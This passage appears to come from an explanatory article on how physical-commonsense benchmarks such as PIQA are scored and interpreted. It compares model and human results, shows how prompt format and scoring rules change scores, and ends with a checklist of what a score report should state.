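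| Scenes | V-JEPA 2 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 75.6 | 63.8 |
| Collisions | 83.8 | 80.3 |
| Dominoes | 58.2 | 68.7 |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9 | 87.7 |
| All eight kinds | 73.2 | 74.2 |

The near-tie depends on the mix of scenes. Without the rolling and sliding scenes, some of which are sensitive to how the simulator drew them, the model would lead by 72.8% to 72.3%. Reporting only the average also hides a ten-point weakness on dominoes.

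Li and colleagues also report that the model disagreed with people on 26.4% of the videos, while people disagreed with each other on only 4.8%. The second figure understates how much individuals disagree, because it compares the majority votes of two groups of about 50 people. If three-quarters of people expect the objects to touch, the majorities of two large groups will nearly always agree, but two people picked at random will disagree 37.5% of the time. It would be fairer to compare the model's figure with how often one person disagrees with the majority. The differences between kinds of scene don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the model and people reach their answers differently.

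### How the evaluator asks

The scoring rule and the wording of the prompt can change a score by more than the gap between a model and people. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Xiang Lorraine Li and colleagues (2021) measured these effects by varying the scoring rule, the prompt format, and whether the score covered the whole text or only the answer. They tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher on PIQA and three other datasets.

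| Dataset | Difference (points) | Best choices (%) | Worst choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 19.7 | 70.5 | 50.8 |
| PIQA | 16.2 | 78.7 | 62.5 |
| Social IQa | 4.6 | 48.5 | 43.9 |
| WinoGrande | 2.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 |

They changed one kind of choice at a time, so the full range could be even wider.

The problem hasn't gone away. *Models Know Models Best* reports average scores for 22 open models, tested either by having them choose a letter or by measuring the likelihood they assigned to each answer.

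| Dataset | Letter (%) | Likelihood (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |

The better format depends on the item. Likelihood scoring suits items where the answer continues the text, while answering with a letter suits questions whose options have to be compared. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the gap, but often didn't close it, even with ten examples.

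It might seem fairer to choose the better format for each item. The same paper describes a classifier that does this, and it raised the PIQA score of Llama 3.2 1B from 76.7% to 88.4%. However, the classifier also received the position of the right answer. Suppose a model always picks A when it has to choose a letter. The classifier could then use letters whenever the answer is A and likelihood for everything else. If half the right answers are A, the model would score

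$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.767 \approx 0.88$$

without knowing anything new. This is so close to the reported score that the gain may well come from the leaked position.

Format can also reverse the ranking of two models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice cybersecurity test. Gemma-4 beat Qwen3.6 by 86.6% to 59.2% when scored by likelihood, but lost by 45.7% to 85.9% with written answers. The subject isn't physical commonsense, but the scoring methods are the same.

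People read both answers before choosing. Having a model write its answer matches this more closely than scoring by likelihood does, so it is a better basis for claims about human-level performance. Global PIQA uses likelihood only for models not trained to follow instructions, and has the others write their answers.

### Whether the score predicts anything else

People care about a PIQA score because they expect a model that scores high to handle other physical situations well. A score's predictive validity is how accurately it predicts this performance. Gevers and Daelemans tested it in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026).

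The study tested 23 open models from six families on four commonsense benchmarks (PIQA, HellaSwag, Social IQa and WinoGrande) and on a repaired version of each. Two of the repairs reworded items and the other two removed faulty ones, cutting HellaSwag from about 10,000 items to 1,500. It also tested them on eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, and on three control tests: one of grammar, one of mathematics and logic, and one of advanced science.

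Three of the four repaired benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order as the originals. The exception was WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande, and it predicted performance on other tasks less well than the original. Its rank correlation with a task about false beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. A repair can still be worthwhile because it makes individual errors easier to interpret, but a cleaner dataset doesn't necessarily predict performance on other tasks better.

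PIQA had the highest average correlation with the eight tasks, at only 0.38. Models moved an average of 5.65 places between their PIQA ranking and their ranking on another task. If the second ranking had been random, they would have moved

$$\frac{23^2 - 1}{3 \times 23} \approx 7.7$$

places, so PIQA's ranking was only modestly better than a shuffled list.

Gevers and Daelemans next asked whether the benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. After they removed the effects of model size, model family and the control tests, and corrected for the many comparisons, none of the correlations remained significant. Relationships may still exist, because 23 models leave little data after so many adjustments, and some of the correlations were still large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP.

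They also tried to predict each family's scores from the other five. The last column below gives *R*², the share of the variation in accuracy explained by the best prediction using commonsense scores. A negative value means the prediction did worse than giving every model the average score.

| Task | What the model has to work out | Items | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a misinformed person believes | 192 | 0.48 |
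| TRIP | Whether a household story is physically plausible | about 100 | 0.45 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | 0.24 |
| TimeDial | Which time fits a conversation | 60 | Positive |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating | 121 | Not positive |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | Not positive |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a remark uses | about 100 | Negative |
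| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | Negative |

For TRIP, model size and the control tests alone explained only about 4% of the variation, so the commonsense scores added a good deal to the prediction. This is encouraging for physical commonsense, but the prediction combined all four benchmarks, so it doesn't show what PIQA contributes alone. TRIP also resembles PIQA and HellaSwag in that the model picks the most sensible of several short texts. Across all the tasks, benchmarks predicted tasks of their own kind no better than tasks of other kinds.

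A model that gets half of the study's 31 items right has a standard error of nine points, which is enough noise to hide a real relationship. All the scores come from likelihoods, which kept the tests uniform but may have ranked the models differently than written answers would. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and current ones score so close together on PIQA that their order there probably predicts even less. None of the eight tasks involves handling an object, so the study can't show whether a high PIQA score predicts how well a robot would do so.

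### What a report of a score should state

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing standard errors and paired differences between models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires the number of human participants and any important differences between their test and the model's. Builders of physical commonsense datasets could adopt both rules. A report of a score should state:

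- the dataset's version and split, the number of items, and how many templates or scenes they come from
- the exact model, the date of the test, and any training on the dataset
- the prompt, the number of worked examples and the scoring rule, with the range of scores if the evaluator tried several
- the number of runs and their average, as well as the best one
- the standard error, allowing for related items, and the paired difference for any comparison
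- chance accuracy and the answer-only baseline
- how many people took the test, how the builders chose and trained them, and what they saw
- people's average individual score as well as any majority vote
- evidence from other tasks, if the claim goes beyond the dataset
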